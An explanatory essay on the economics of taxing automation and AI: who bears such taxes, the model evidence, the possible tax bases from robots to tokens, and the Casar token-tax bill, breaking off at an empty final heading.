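If automation has lowered prices, a tax that slows it would probably make buyers pay more than they otherwise would. If the savings went into profits instead, owners have more to lose. The best evidence comes from French manufacturing between 1995 and 2017. In *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2020) compared firms that imported machines from different foreign suppliers. When a supplier became more productive than others, its existing French customers had a reason to buy more machines even if demand for their own products had not changed.

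A 1 percent increase in a firm's industrial equipment raised its sales by nearly 0.4 percent and its profit by 0.8 to 1.1 percent. Hourly wages did not measurably change. Across whole industries, 1 percent more equipment was associated with producer prices 0.11 to 0.20 percent lower. This is only a correlation, because the comparison of suppliers was too imprecise to estimate prices directly. Aghion and colleagues also inferred the effect on prices from the rise in sales, using other researchers' estimates of how readily customers switch between suppliers, and estimated a similar drop of 0.12 to 0.25 percent.

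The owners' share of the gain is smaller than the percentages suggest, because profit is only a small part of sales. If profit were 10 percent of sales, a 1 percent rise in profit would equal 0.1 percent of sales, while buyers would save 0.11 to 0.20 percent. On that assumption, buyers gained at least as much as owners. If the relationship also held in reverse, a tax that reduced equipment by 10 percent would raise prices by 1 to 2 percent.

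Foreign competition would limit such a price increase. In the French data, industries that invested more gained sales and jobs mainly where imports were a large part of the market, apparently by winning customers from foreign producers. If France alone taxed machines, manufacturers in those industries would struggle to raise prices, so owners would bear more of the tax and some workers would lose their jobs to competitors abroad. In an article for the business school IESE, one of the study's economists opposes robot taxes, arguing that firms that automate produce more cheaply, sell more and hire more people.

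That argument is less secure for machines that directly replace workers. In *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2023) also studied French manufacturers but looked at industrial robots instead of equipment in general. They measured each firm's exposure to robots by how many of its workers did tasks that robots can do and how common robots were in its industry. More exposed firms cut jobs and produced more value per worker, but their sales did not clearly rise. The researchers infer that firms that become more productive do not always lower their prices relative to competitors. When they included other machinery for lifting, handling and welding, the effect on employment was no longer statistically significant, which may explain much of the disagreement with Aghion and colleagues. Bonfiglioli and colleagues did not measure prices or profits directly,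 so owners' gains from robots remain uncertain.

The evidence on AI is newer and weaker, but most of it also points to lower prices. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) compared the US industries that used AI most with the rest of the private sector. In 2022 and 2023, prices in the AI-intensive industries grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly than expected from earlier trends. Labour's share of costs fell in those industries and capital's share rose.

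Two points a year is too large a difference to credit to AI at such an early stage. Energy and supply problems were pushing up many prices at the time, and may have affected industries such as software less than manufacturing or transport. Highfill and Samuels do not claim that AI caused the difference, and they note that AI could raise prices at first because it requires expensive engineers, equipment and electricity.

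European figures are smaller. In *AI and Inflation*, Swedroe (2026) reports that Borowski, Fidrmuc and Jaworski compared industries in 24 EU countries. Where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher, producer-price inflation was 0.3 to 0.6 points lower. The relationship was strongest in services and absent where few firms used AI. This is again a correlation, and industries that adopt AI early may differ in other ways that hold down their prices.

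Of these AI studies, only the Italian one looks at both profits and prices in the same firms. Firms that adopted AI became more profitable and expected to raise their own prices by less than other firms did. This is consistent with owners and buyers sharing the savings, although the survey recorded expected rather than actual prices. Only about 11 percent of the firms used AI when surveyed in 2024. An early adopter can keep much of its saving while most rivals still have higher costs. Once those rivals adopt AI too, competition should pass more of the saving to buyers. A tax on all of the firms would then also fall more heavily on buyers.

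## Who bears the tax once wages, saving and capital adjust

The owners of taxed machines may bear an automation tax at first but escape most of it within a decade. They can invest less in machines until the remaining ones earn enough to restore the old after-tax return, as in Nakatani and Miyamoto's model. They can spend the money they would have invested, or invest it abroad.

The tax then usually falls on whoever cannot leave. Brookings' *Rethinking the Corporate Income Tax* (2022) describes how workers and landowners, who are less mobile, earn less when capital moves overseas. Workers produce less when they have fewer machines, and land loses value when businesses want fewer sites. The Cato Institute (2026) uses this argument against taxes on AI inputs, which it expects to reduce investment and so fall on workers.

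But a machine that takes over a worker's task competes with that worker, so taxing it also increases demand for the worker's labour. According to TaxProf Blog, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that advanced AI and robotics undermine the usual view that capital and labour complement each other.

### Both forces in one example

Bastani and colleagues' production model includes both forces. Every task is essential, spending is divided equally among tasks, and people who lose one task find work in another. Suppose machines do 50 of 100 tasks, the wage is $50,000, and a machine costs 20 percent less. New software would let machines take over five more tasks, but a tax could keep people doing them.

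| | Wage | Output |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the five tasks | $50,000 | 100 |
| Machines take them over, and investors supply more machines at the same cost | $51,250 | 114 |
| Machines take them over, but the total number of machines is fixed | $45,300 | 100.6 |

If investors supply more machines, automating the five tasks makes production cheaper, and firms compete for workers to do the other 45 tasks. A tax that prevents this automation costs each worker $1,250 a year. If the number of machines is fixed, machines for the five tasks have to come from the 50 tasks that already use them. The displaced workers crowd into the remaining 45 tasks without any additional equipment, so the wage falls, and a tax that prevents the automation saves each worker $4,700.

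Bastani and colleagues find the same reversal with European data. In their main scenario, automation raises wages by 2.8 percent if capital is available at a constant cost, but lowers them by 9 to 10 percent if the capital stock is fixed.

Most economies lie between these extremes. Let ε_K be the percentage by which the supply of machines rises when their earnings rise by 1 percent. The model's equations imply that automating slightly more tasks raises the wage if

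(1 + ε_K) × ln(w/c) > 1/(1 − α)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Otherwise, it lowers the wage, and a tax that prevents it helps workers.

When machines do half of all tasks and cost 80 percent of the wage, automation raises wages only if ε_K, the elasticity of capital supply, is above about 8. The threshold falls to 1.9 if machines cost half the wage and to 0.7 if they cost 30 percent. If they cost 10 percent, wages rise even with a fixed number of machines. A tax is therefore most likely to raise wages when it blocks machines that are barely cheaper than workers.

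The threshold also rises as automation spreads, which gives Trammell and Patel's argument some support. With 90 percent of tasks automated and machines costing 30 percent of the wage, the threshold for ε_K is 7.3. These results are for identical workers. When workers differ, a clerk who loses a well-paid job may be worse off even if the average wage rises.

A per-unit tax also covers tasks that firms would automate anyway. Suppose it adds 5 percent to the cost of the 50 tasks that machines already do, and firms keep using machines for all of them. If the number of machines is fixed, their owners pay the whole tax and the wage stays at $50,000. If investors insist on their old return, the wage falls to about $47,620. The government then collects about $2,270 per worker, so workers lose just over $100 each if they receive all of it. In the long run, workers can bear nearly the whole tax, and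 how much worse off they are depends on who gets the revenue.

Foreign ownership gives a government another reason to tax machines where they operate. Bastani and colleagues calculate how much the deficit grows in their main scenario when foreign investors finance all the additional capital and public services keep pace with demand. It grows by 2.9 percent of total income if governments tax only their own residents' capital income, and by 0.8 percent if they tax capital where firms use it. A tax per automated task would also reach foreign owners. However, the calculation assumes these investors accept a lower return, and they may move their capital elsewhere instead.

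### A model in which people save and change skills

Bayraktar models an economy in which wages, saving and capital all adjust. Households are either low-skilled or high-skilled, and high-skilled workers are initially 1.67 times as productive as low-skilled ones. Households move between the two groups over time. They cannot borrow or insure themselves against becoming low-skilled, so they save, and their savings finance the economy's capital.

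Firms choose an automation level α, which in this model is an index of how far the technology has spread and not a literal share of tasks. They pay τα in tax and stop automating where

M − φ − kα − τ = 0

Here φ is a constant cost per unit of automation and kα is the rising cost. M replaces the saving s in the basic model and is the gain from slightly more automation before subtracting these costs. It equals the change in output plus the wages saved, so it varies with wages, capital and the size of the two groups.

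Bayraktar compares two scenarios. In the adverse one, automation replaces much low-skilled work, makes it harder to become high-skilled, and makes existing capital obsolete faster. In the productivity-led one, it replaces less work, raises productivity more and does little damage to existing capital.

In the model, the firm has a different motive for automating in each scenario. In the adverse scenario, the first small step of automation reduces output by 0.28 per unit of automation but saves 0.88 in wages. The firm gains 0.60 even though the economy produces less, because the displaced workers have no other work. In the productivity-led scenario, the first step adds 0.88 to output and saves only 0.11 in wages.

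The table shows the long-run results, in units of output. Pay is per worker and excludes rebates. Pay at taxes of 0.10 and 0.20 is calculated from the model's wage equation.

| Scenario and tax | α | Low-skilled pay | High-skilled pay | Consumption | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse, no tax | 0.526 | 0.147 | 1.586 | 0.609 | 2.036 |
| Adverse, tax of 0.10, equal rebates | 0.393 | 0.210 | 1.411 | 0.763 | 1.991 |
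| Adverse, tax of 0.20, larger rebates for the poor | 0.284 | 0.284 | 1.299 | 0.899 | 2.025 |
| Adverse, tax of 0.589 | 0 | 0.671 | 1.119 | 1.246 | 2.540 |
| Productivity-led, no tax | 0.427 | 0.496 | 2.115 | 1.474 | 4.144 |
| Productivity-led, automation stopped | 0 | 0.671 | 1.119 | 1.246 | 2.540 |

In the adverse scenario, M − φ is 0.589 when α is zero, so a tax of that size stops automation and raises no revenue. Consumption still doubles, entirely because there is no automation. Taxes of 0.10 and 0.20 raise 0.039 and 0.057, and Bayraktar assumes that 15 percent of this revenue is lost in collection.

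High-skilled households also gain in the long run when the tax stops automation, although their pay falls by 29 percent. With automation, those with little wealth earn 1.586 but spend only 0.595, because they may soon become low-skilled and earn less than a tenth as much. Without automation, they earn 1.119 and spend 1.055. The return on capital is also higher without automation, at 13.8 percent compared with 0.1 percent, because existing capital lasts longer and each unit produces more. The tax benefits every group, which is unusual, because automation is so harmful in this scenario.

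In the productivity-led scenario, stopping automation raises low-skilled pay by about a third but nearly halves high-skilled pay. Total consumption falls by 15 percent and capital by 39 percent. Low-skilled households with little wealth would still be better off, because they consume more without automation (0.844) than with it (0.702). The government therefore has a reason to share the gains from automation with these households, but stopping automation would eliminate those gains.

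### Who receives the rebates and the profits

Bayraktar also varies how the government returns the revenue. With a tax of 0.10, automation is 0.393 and consumption is 0.763 if everyone receives an equal payment, compared with 0.400 and 0.759 if payments are proportional to wages, so the choice hardly affects automation or consumption. Capital is higher with wage-based payments, at 2.102 instead of 1.991, probably because equal payments give poor households more security and less reason to save.

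How the government divides the payments matters much more to individual households. With a tax of 0.20, everyone receives 0.048 if payments are equal. If the government favours people with low wealth and low pay, the poorest low-skilled households receive 0.112 and the wealthiest high-skilled ones 0.004. The poorest spend about 28 cents of each additional dollar, twice as much as the wealthiest, so favouring them also leads to more immediate spending.

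Spreading the ownership of automation profits has a much smaller effect. When domestic households receive 60 percent of these profits instead of none, consumption rises only from 0.602 to 0.611 and capital from 1.993 to 2.050, while automation barely changes. The effect is small because the profits are only about 2 percent of output in the adverse scenario, and households that lose their wages own little of the capital that would entitle them to a share. If AI were far more profitable than in this scenario, ownership could matter more.

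### Why these are scenarios

Bayraktar chose the costs in the adverse scenario to produce an automation level of about one half. In that scenario, obsolescence raises capital depreciation from 6 to 19 percent, an assumption that no direct estimate supports.

Consumption is particularly sensitive to how automation affects skill mobility. At the same automation level, consumption would be 0.889 instead of 0.609 if automation had no effect on movement between the two skill groups, and 1.162 if it helped people become high-skilled. These differences are larger than the effect of a tax of 0.10, and Bayraktar has no evidence on which assumption is right.

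The results also compare economies that have finished adjusting, leaving out the years in which people change jobs and build up savings, so they cannot show whether today's workers would gain from the tax. The model shows which facts a government would need to know, but the figure of 0.589 is not a recommended tax rate.

### What the revenue can do

Payments to households, such as lump-sum rebates, mainly change who is better off, although they can affect automation slightly by changing saving and wages.

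Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old and new earnings. It reduces the spending lost with each layoff, though it doesn't directly change the firm's costs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas make this point about insurance for displaced workers in general. If each displaced worker in their seven-firm example receives the tax paid on their old position, the corrective tax formula gives 0.21 instead of 0.30, and firms automate 45.5 percent of tasks instead of 35 percent. Good insurance would therefore justify a lower tax and more automation.

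In Bayraktar's adverse scenario, removing automation's effect on skill mobility, as successful retraining could, raises consumption by as much as a tax of 0.20 with equal rebates, without reducing automation. However, his model doesn't include the cost of retraining or show that a programme could achieve this. In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu considers reforms to unemployment insurance and the tax treatment of training worthwhile whatever happens with AI.

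Cutting employers' payroll taxes discourages automation by making workers cheaper. In the basic example with 100 positions, a $9,000 tax per automated position combined with a $6,000 payroll tax cut per remaining worker has the same effect on automation as the $15,000 tax, because a firm that replaces a worker pays the $9,000 and loses the $6,000 cut. The tax on the 40 automated positions raises $360,000, exactly what the payroll tax cut for the 60 workers costs, so the firm loses only the $225,000 in forgone savings.

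A cut in employers' payroll taxes protects jobs from automation only while it makes workers cheaper to employ. The Cato Institute's *Have we learned anything new about who pays corporate tax* points out that workers bear most of these taxes through lower wages. If competition for workers eventually turned the whole cut into higher pay, a worker would cost as much as before and firms would automate more again. If only part of the cut went into pay, it would still protect some jobs.

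Bayraktar proposes a surcharge on large firms' excess profits from AI to fund a tax credit for workers in exposed jobs. He enters the surcharge in the firm's condition as if it were a per-unit tax. But a tax on profits may not change the automation decision at all, so the proposal is better suited to compensating workers than to slowing automation.

US Senator Ron Wyden has proposed an excise tax on new data centres to help the workers and communities most affected, according to Gordon and Patel in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*. The tax would affect a firm's choice between a worker and a machine only indirectly, through the price of computing.

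Taxes and benefits already compensate people for some of what they lose to automation. *AI, Automation and Taxation* (Bastani and Waldenström, 2024) describes a study of 14 European countries from 2006 to 2018, when the use of robots grew quickly. Robots reduced relative wages and employment in the most exposed groups but hardly changed inequality in household income, because benefits and other earners in the household cushioned the loss. Countries with weaker benefits may not get the same result, and a larger wave of automation would put more strain on the tax and benefit system.

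### What workers would choose

In *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, Atolia, Holland and Kreamer (2024) use a model of the United States to test whether workers would tax machines heavily if they could set taxes themselves. In the model, workers own no capital, outnumber the entrepreneurs who own it, and vote on taxes and on a payment to themselves.

In the long run, workers choose a tax of 45.4 percent on capital income and about 9 percent on wages. The actual US averages from 2007 to 2019 were 31.9 and 23.1 percent. The best rate on capital is

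t_K = G + (1 − G) × γ/(γ + ρ + δ)

where G is the share of output that the government uses for its own spending, 9.07 percent. Workers discount the future at γ = 6 percent a year and entrepreneurs at ρ = 4 percent, and δ = 5 percent is depreciation. If workers were as patient as entrepreneurs, the formula would give 37 percent. The rate does not depend on how much firms automate.

The after-tax rate of return can be a misleading measure of who bears a capital tax in the long run. Entrepreneurs earn 4 percent after tax under both the actual rates and the higher capital tax, because they respond to the higher tax by investing less until their return recovers. But they end up with 22 percent less capital and consume 22 percent less. Wages before tax are 13 percent lower. Workers receive larger payments and pay less tax on their wages, yet they still consume 0.2 percent less. They would nevertheless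 vote for the higher tax, because they could consume more while the capital stock shrank and they care more about the near future.

Atolia and colleagues then let the automated share of tasks rise gradually from 50 to about 62 percent. Workers respond by temporarily cutting the capital tax, because faster investment raises their later wages and payments. The temporary cut adds 0.68 percentage points to workers' welfare gain from automation, but 21.6 points to that of entrepreneurs, compared with a constant tax. Workers first give up part of their payments, while entrepreneurs benefit from the start.

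Workers also reject a special tax on machines that replace them. They receive the gains from more efficient production through the payment, so they want firms to use capital wherever it produces most. This resembles the production-efficiency argument and requires similar assumptions: all workers are identical, they can move freely between tasks, and the government can pay them the proceeds of the capital tax. Atolia and colleagues acknowledge that the result might not hold without these assumptions. A clerk who cannot become an engineer, or who doubts that the payment will arrive, could reasonably vote for the robot tax.

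### Evidence from business taxes

The closest evidence on long-run incidence comes from taxes on company profits. Estimates of the share that workers bear range from zero to about three-quarters.

Economists disagree about how much of the corporate tax workers bear. Gabriel Zucman argues that shareholders received the whole benefit of the 2017 cut in US corporate taxes, according to the Tax Policy Center. The Cato Institute, which favours lower taxes, holds that workers pay more than half of the corporate tax and probably three-quarters. Several studies of tax changes fall in between. Fuest, Peichl and Siegloch found that German workers bear about half of local business taxes. Suárez Serrato and Zidar estimated that US workers bear 35 to 40 percent of the corporate tax and that owners bear the largest share. After reviewing the research in *Who Really Pays?*, Salmon (2025) concludes that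 workers may bear a substantial part, particularly in open economies.

Landowners also bear part of the burden of corporate taxes. In *Capitalists, Workers and Landlords*, Gstrein, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) study the effects on firm owners, workers, and owners of residential and commercial property. Higher corporate taxes reduce profits, wages, and residential and commercial property prices, according to an abstract quoted in the Center for Freedom and Prosperity's *Part II*. These four groups don't include the firms' customers, so the breakdown omits any burden that reaches people through higher consumer prices.

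The workers who bear corporate taxes are often well paid. Firms share part of their unusually high profits with employees, especially managers and executives, so a tax on those profits reduces high salaries as well as dividends (Brookings, 2024). Brookings' *Rethinking the incidence of the corporate income tax* finds that including this effect raises the estimated burden on labour but leaves the share borne by the highest-income households about the same. Research described by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth similarly finds that owners and executives receive most of the gains from business tax breaks, and attributes this to lower-paid workers' weak bargaining position.

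*Micro vs. macro corporate tax incidence* shows that wage effects estimated by comparing firms can be far from the true effect across the whole economy. If a tax lowers wages everywhere, including at firms that do not pay it, even a good comparison of taxed and untaxed firms will miss the fall common to both.

These estimates are also hard to apply to automation. A profit tax covers all of a company's business, including machines that make its workers more productive, and part of it falls on unusually high profits that investors would earn anyway. A per-task tax applies even if the firm makes no profit, and it directly changes the choice between a worker and a machine. The industries may also differ. The economists Cloyne, Kurt and Surico found that US manufacturers respond much more strongly to corporate taxes than service firms do, and much of the work that AI can take over is in services.

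If workers bore 40 percent of the $600,000 in tax in the basic example, as with US corporate taxes, they would lose $240,000 a year in wages. But the tax also saves 30 people's jobs. If those people would otherwise have recovered only 30 percent of their pay, they gain $1.05 million a year, more than four times the wages lost. If they would soon have found equally good jobs, they gain almost nothing, and workers as a whole lose.

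## What the tax would be charged on

Every estimate so far of a per-unit tax's effects assumes that the tax authority can count automated tasks. Firms record wages, equipment, software bills and sales, but not how many tasks machines have taken over, and it is hard to say what such a record should contain.

Suppose a clerk spends an hour on each insurance claim, and AI software cuts this to 15 minutes. If the insurer handles as many claims as before, it needs only a quarter of its clerks. If lower costs bring in four times as many claims, it keeps them all. The software is the same in both cases, so an inspector could not tell by examining it whether it helps workers or replaces them. If a new insurer uses the software from its first day, the tax authority would have to guess how many more clerks it would otherwise have hired.

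Governments would therefore have to tax something else that they can observe. Faivre and Cen say that for a corrective tax, the authority must be able to verify the taxed quantity from records, the quantity should track the harm closely, and the taxpayer must be able to reduce it, because otherwise the tax cannot change behaviour.

### Robots and equipment deductions

A tax on each robot changes the decision to buy one, but it misses software that replaces office workers and covers robots that make workers more productive. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a policy institute, asks, "What counts as one robot?" If the law charged a fixed amount per robot, a warehouse could reduce its tax by replacing ten small robots with one large system with ten arms.

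Bill Gates proposed in 2017 that a robot be taxed as much as the worker it replaces. At the labour tax rate of 25.5 percent from Acemoglu and colleagues, the charge in the worked example would be 0.255 per task, and the automation rate would fall from 0.70 to 0.445. This is close to a per-unit tax on automation, but the tax authority would have to match each robot with a worker.

Another possibility, raised in a draft report for the European Parliament, was to make companies disclose how much robots and AI contributed to their results so that governments could tax that contribution. In February 2017, the Parliament called for new laws on robotics but rejected a robot tax. Companies' disclosures would have been hard to verify. If software prepares an insurance claim and a person has to approve it, the insurer needs both to earn any revenue, so there is no obvious way to divide that revenue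 between them.

Withdrawing tax deductions for automation equipment would at least start from figures that firms already report. Suppose the corporate tax rate is 21 percent and a firm can still deduct wages and integration costs but not the cost of its machines. A machine that costs 0.3 per task then affects the firm's decision as if it cost 0.38, and α falls from 0.70 to 0.62. As with any percentage tax, the effect shrinks when machines get cheaper.

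However, the tax authority would have to decide which equipment automates work. South Korea's credit for automation equipment, for example, also covered some tools that help workers. *Position* rates this kind of tax as hard to audit.

A firm could avoid losing equipment deductions by paying an AI company a monthly fee instead of buying equipment, because it can deduct the fee as an ordinary expense. The AI company owns the equipment, but losing the deduction costs it nothing in a year when it has no taxable profit. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable.

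### Layoffs

A tax on layoffs applies directly to what most supporters of a robot tax want to discourage. The New York State Assembly's *robot tax act* (2025) would add a surcharge for companies that use technology to displace workers. According to BillTrack50's summary of the bill, the surcharge equals all the taxes and fees paid for the displaced worker's last year of employment, and technology includes machinery, AI and computer applications. The bill was in committee in January 2026, a year after its introduction.

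Such a charge does not shrink when AI gets cheaper, and it does not apply to software that helps workers as long as nobody loses a job. But the firm pays it only once. If the taxes on a $50,000 job came to $5,000, a single payment of that amount would be equivalent to about $650 a year for ten years at 5 percent interest, compared with a corrective tax for lost demand of $15,000 a year.

The firm also has a lot of control over whether it owes the tax. It can attribute a layoff to weak sales, or wait for people to leave and not replace them. It can close a department and buy the same service from a company that has already automated. A new firm that uses AI from the start pays nothing, which gives it an advantage over older rivals. If an employer expects to automate a job within a few years, the surcharge is a reason not to hire anyone for it now.

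Better statistics would help only to a point. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a proposal in the US Congress to make large employers disclose AI-related layoffs, and a bipartisan Senate bill to improve federal tracking of them. But employers would have less reason to report these layoffs honestly once a tax depended on their reports.

New York's *Assembly Bill A5429A* (2025) would require certain businesses to send the state an assessment of AI's effects before they start using it. It would also impose a surcharge on certain corporations that use AI or data mining, and on those that displace more than a threshold number of employees. A company could therefore owe the surcharge without having replaced anyone, and one that does replace workers could avoid the displacement test by stopping just below the threshold.

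### Payroll compared with revenue

Tax authorities already know what firms pay their staff and how much they sell, so a government could tax firms whose payroll is small relative to revenue. Such a tax would not require the government to define AI or a layoff.

Suppose a call centre has revenue of $10 million and a payroll of $5 million, and the government charges 30 percent of any amount by which payroll falls short of half of revenue. If the centre replaces 30 people who each earn $50,000, it owes $450,000. That is $15,000 per job, the same as the corrective tax, however cheap the AI is. When this firm decides whether to replace a worker, the tax has the same effect as a per-unit tax on automation.

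But the ratio also changes for other reasons. If the call centre keeps all its staff and AI lets them serve 43 percent more customers, payroll falls to 35 percent of revenue, the same ratio as after the layoffs. It would then owe about $643,000, more than if it had replaced 30 people. In effect, the government would tax revenue at 15 percent and subsidise wages at 30 percent, so a firm that grew by making its workers more productive would pay heavily.

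The tax would also penalise industries that have always needed few workers, such as oil refining. Comparing each firm with its own past would avoid this, but new firms have no earlier records to compare. Owners could reduce the tax by paying themselves salaries instead of dividends. And if the centre moved 30 jobs to an outside contractor, its payroll would shrink even though people still did the work.

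### Tokens and computing power

In August 2026, Gates proposed taxing AI tokens as well as robots. Pringle reports that Gates expects the tax to slow the move away from human labour "a little" and to raise money for retraining and a stronger safety net. OnLabor, a blog about labour law, likens the price of a token to a wage for machine labour, on which businesses don't pay the payroll taxes they owe on human wages.

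AI often costs firms less than the labour it replaces, though, so taxing both at the same rate would raise less from AI. Suppose the government took 25.5 percent of what firms pay for AI, the same share it takes of what they pay for labour. A task with an AI cost of 0.3 would bring in about 0.10, compared with 0.255 when a person does it. Equal rates would remove the tax system's bias towards machines, but the government would still lose more than half of the tax on each such task.

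The effect of a token tax over time depends on whether it is a percentage or a fixed charge. If the whole AI cost in the worked example goes on tokens, a 50 percent tax and a fixed charge per token both initially add 0.15 to the cost of a task. The table shows what happens as AI changes, with a wage of 1 and k = 1.

| Change in AI | AI cost per task | 50% tax adds | Automation rate | Fixed token charge adds | Automation rate |
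|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.15 | 55% | 0.15 | 55% |
| Tokens cost 90% less | 0.03 | 0.015 | 95.5% | 0.15 | 82% |
| Each task needs 90% fewer tokens | 0.03 | 0.015 | 95.5% | 0.015 | 95.5% |
| Tokens cost 90% less, but each task needs three times as many | 0.09 | 0.045 | 86.5% | 0.45 | 46% |

If tokens become 90 percent cheaper, a fixed charge that was half the token price becomes five times the price. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, summarises the objection that such a tax would become confiscatory. It says token prices have fallen roughly 200-fold a year, much faster than the five- to tenfold fall that Gundlach and colleagues found for a given level of performance.

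But a firm deciding whether to replace a worker compares the cost of AI with the wage, and the charge has not changed relative to the wage. The objection is stronger for uses that replace nobody. A nurse might use AI to check for drug interactions many times a day at almost no cost, and a charge of five times the token price could end these useful checks without saving any jobs.

With a fixed charge per token, the tax on a task would also change as models change. If a new model reasons at greater length and uses three times as many tokens, the tax per task triples, even though AI replaces the same amount of human work. If a new model needs far fewer tokens, the tax almost disappears. AI developers could reduce the tax by designing models that write less or that fit more text into each token.

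*Position* makes a similar criticism of a tax on computing operations. If a developer halves the computing needed to produce 1,000 tokens, the tax on those tokens halves, although they are worth as much as before. Tokens are a steadier measure in that case, but they have the same weakness when the number of tokens per task changes.

A tax on computing power is also less selective, because it would change how much firms buy for any purpose. According to the Cato Institute, the economist Simon Johnson calls it a sensible option to consider for slowing automation. A tax on electricity is even less directly tied to automation. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to the electricity that data centres use. They ask whether the electricity used to produce ordinary search results should count as AI use, since those results may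 later help train a model.

### Are token taxes easy to audit?

*Position* argues that token taxes are enforceable because AI companies already count tokens to bill many customers, and most models run in data centres whose operators could check the count. The paper proposes three stages of auditing. First, the data centre operator compares the AI company's reported tokens with its own logs. If that fails, the government charges a standard amount based on typical use of that kind of model, as Norway has done with standard prices to tax oil companies. As a last resort, the AI company has to show outside auditors how its model produced the text.

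*Position* acknowledges that the first two stages do not work yet. Software can split the same text into tokens in several ways, so a company can report a lower count without changing the answer. It can also use a cheaper model than the one it declares, or leave out the tokens used for reasoning hidden from the customer. Even accurate counts vary, because the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others.

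Much of this matters only for a fixed charge per token. *Position* proposes a percentage of the customer's bill, for example 10 cents on each dollar. To collect that, the tax authority mainly needs to know how much the customer paid. If the customer is a business, it will usually deduct the payment from its own taxable profit, so the authority can compare the two companies' records. A percentage tax is therefore easier to audit, but unlike a fixed charge, it loses its effect on automation as tokens get cheaper.

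*Position* proposes exempting businesses, as do Korinek and Lockwood. According to a newspaper survey quoted on TaxProf Blog, the government would tax someone who uses ChatGPT to write a love letter but not someone who uses it for an advertising campaign. The exemption would leave employers' decisions about automation unchanged. It would also let people avoid the tax by buying AI for personal use through a business.

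#### Open models and in-house computing

Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An insurer that runs one on its own computers pays for equipment and electricity but buys no tokens, so there is no sale to tax. *Position* treats this as an unsolved problem and suggests an international register of advanced chips, along with monitoring built into the hardware.

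A register would show who owns the chips, but the authority would still need to know what the chips were being used for. Monitoring every company's computers would be far more intrusive than checking an AI supplier's sales. If the government taxed only purchased tokens, large companies would have a reason to run AI on their own computers instead, while small firms without technical staff would keep paying the tax. A tax on chips would reach both, but it would also tax every other use of the chips.

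#### Foreign suppliers

If a government taxes only domestic AI companies, customers can buy from foreign ones. The AI Daily Brief describes a tax on American providers as a subsidy for their foreign competitors. *Position* instead proposes collecting the tax where the customer is. This would also give countries without their own AI companies some revenue from the AI their residents use.

A government could make business customers report their purchases and pay the tax themselves, as many countries do with value-added tax on imported services. A company with a foreign subsidiary could still have the subsidiary buy the tokens and send home only the finished work.

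Governments that tax foreign AI companies may also face retaliation. *Position* cites the tariffs the United States threatened to impose on countries that tax digital services. It suggests that groups of countries act together, because a large market such as the European Union is harder to pressure.

### The token-tax bill in Congress

The AI Tax and Work Protection Act is the most detailed proposal for a token tax in the United States. Representative Greg Casar and two other House Democrats introduced it on August 6, 2026, according to the U.S. Congress' record of the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). It would apply to companies that develop or modify large AI models or sell access to them. PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, describes two calculations, and the company pays whichever gives the larger amount:

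- 2 percent of the market value of the tokens it processes
- 3 percent of what it receives for AI services, plus certain transactions with related companies

Despite its name, this token tax is a percentage of value, so the tax on each token falls as tokens get cheaper. For most AI companies, it would be a 3 percent tax on revenue. The first calculation gives a larger amount only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the company's taxable sales, which could happen if the company gives away much of its service or uses many tokens itself. Osmonbekov reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a tax at the same rate, 3 percent of revenue from model use, and called it a reasonable solution even though it was against his economic interest.

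*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) says the tax would save jobs by helping to cancel the tax break that companies get when they automate. If AI can do a $50,000 job for $15,000 a year, all of it paid to an AI supplier that passes on the whole tax, the AI costs the employer $450 more. The employer avoids about $3,825 in payroll tax by replacing the worker, so the new tax cancels roughly an eighth of that advantage. In the worked example, the new tax lowers the automation rate from 70 to 69.1 percent. If AI became 90 percent cheaper, the tax would fall to $45.

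The tax is better suited to raising money. Casar argues that, unlike a tax on profits, it would bring in revenue even if employers lay off workers before AI companies make a profit. All the money would go to a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor, which would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and non-profits to create jobs in 17 areas, including child care, housing and local news. The jobs would have to be full-time and come with health insurance and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave.

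The 3 percent rate would raise $3 billion for each $100 billion of AI revenue. If a job cost $75,000 a year including benefits, the $3 billion would pay for 40,000 jobs, before the costs of running the programme.

The bill raises both rates if unemployment exceeds 5 percent under U-4, a measure that also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they believe there is none. The higher rates make more money available when more people need jobs, but unemployment also rises in recessions unrelated to AI. Companies would then pay more for AI while their sales were already falling. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax, but only in an extraordinary national emergency.

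Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration or Acceleration by Taxation*, propose a different trigger. The government would tax automation when real wages fall and subsidise it when they rise. Of the policies they compare in their model, only this one improves welfare both when AI mainly replaces workers and when it mainly helps them. Casar's bill has no such subsidy, because its rates never fall below 2 and 3 percent. Real wages also move for reasons other than AI, such as a jump in energy prices, so either trigger could change the tax at the wrong time.

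Under Casar's bill, a company that runs an open-weight model pays the tax itself if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. This closes part of the in-house gap and spares companies that use the model in other ways. It also brings back the problem with taxing layoffs, because the authority has to establish why the company uses the model. An insurer could say that it wanted to handle more claims, and the authority would have to show that the insurer would otherwise have hired more clerks. Nobody sells the tokens in this case, so the authority would also have to estimate their value.

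The bill went to two House committees and gained one more sponsor in August, but PolicyRisk lists no votes on it. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. If it became law, the tax on transactions would start a year later.

### How close the proposals come to a per-unit tax

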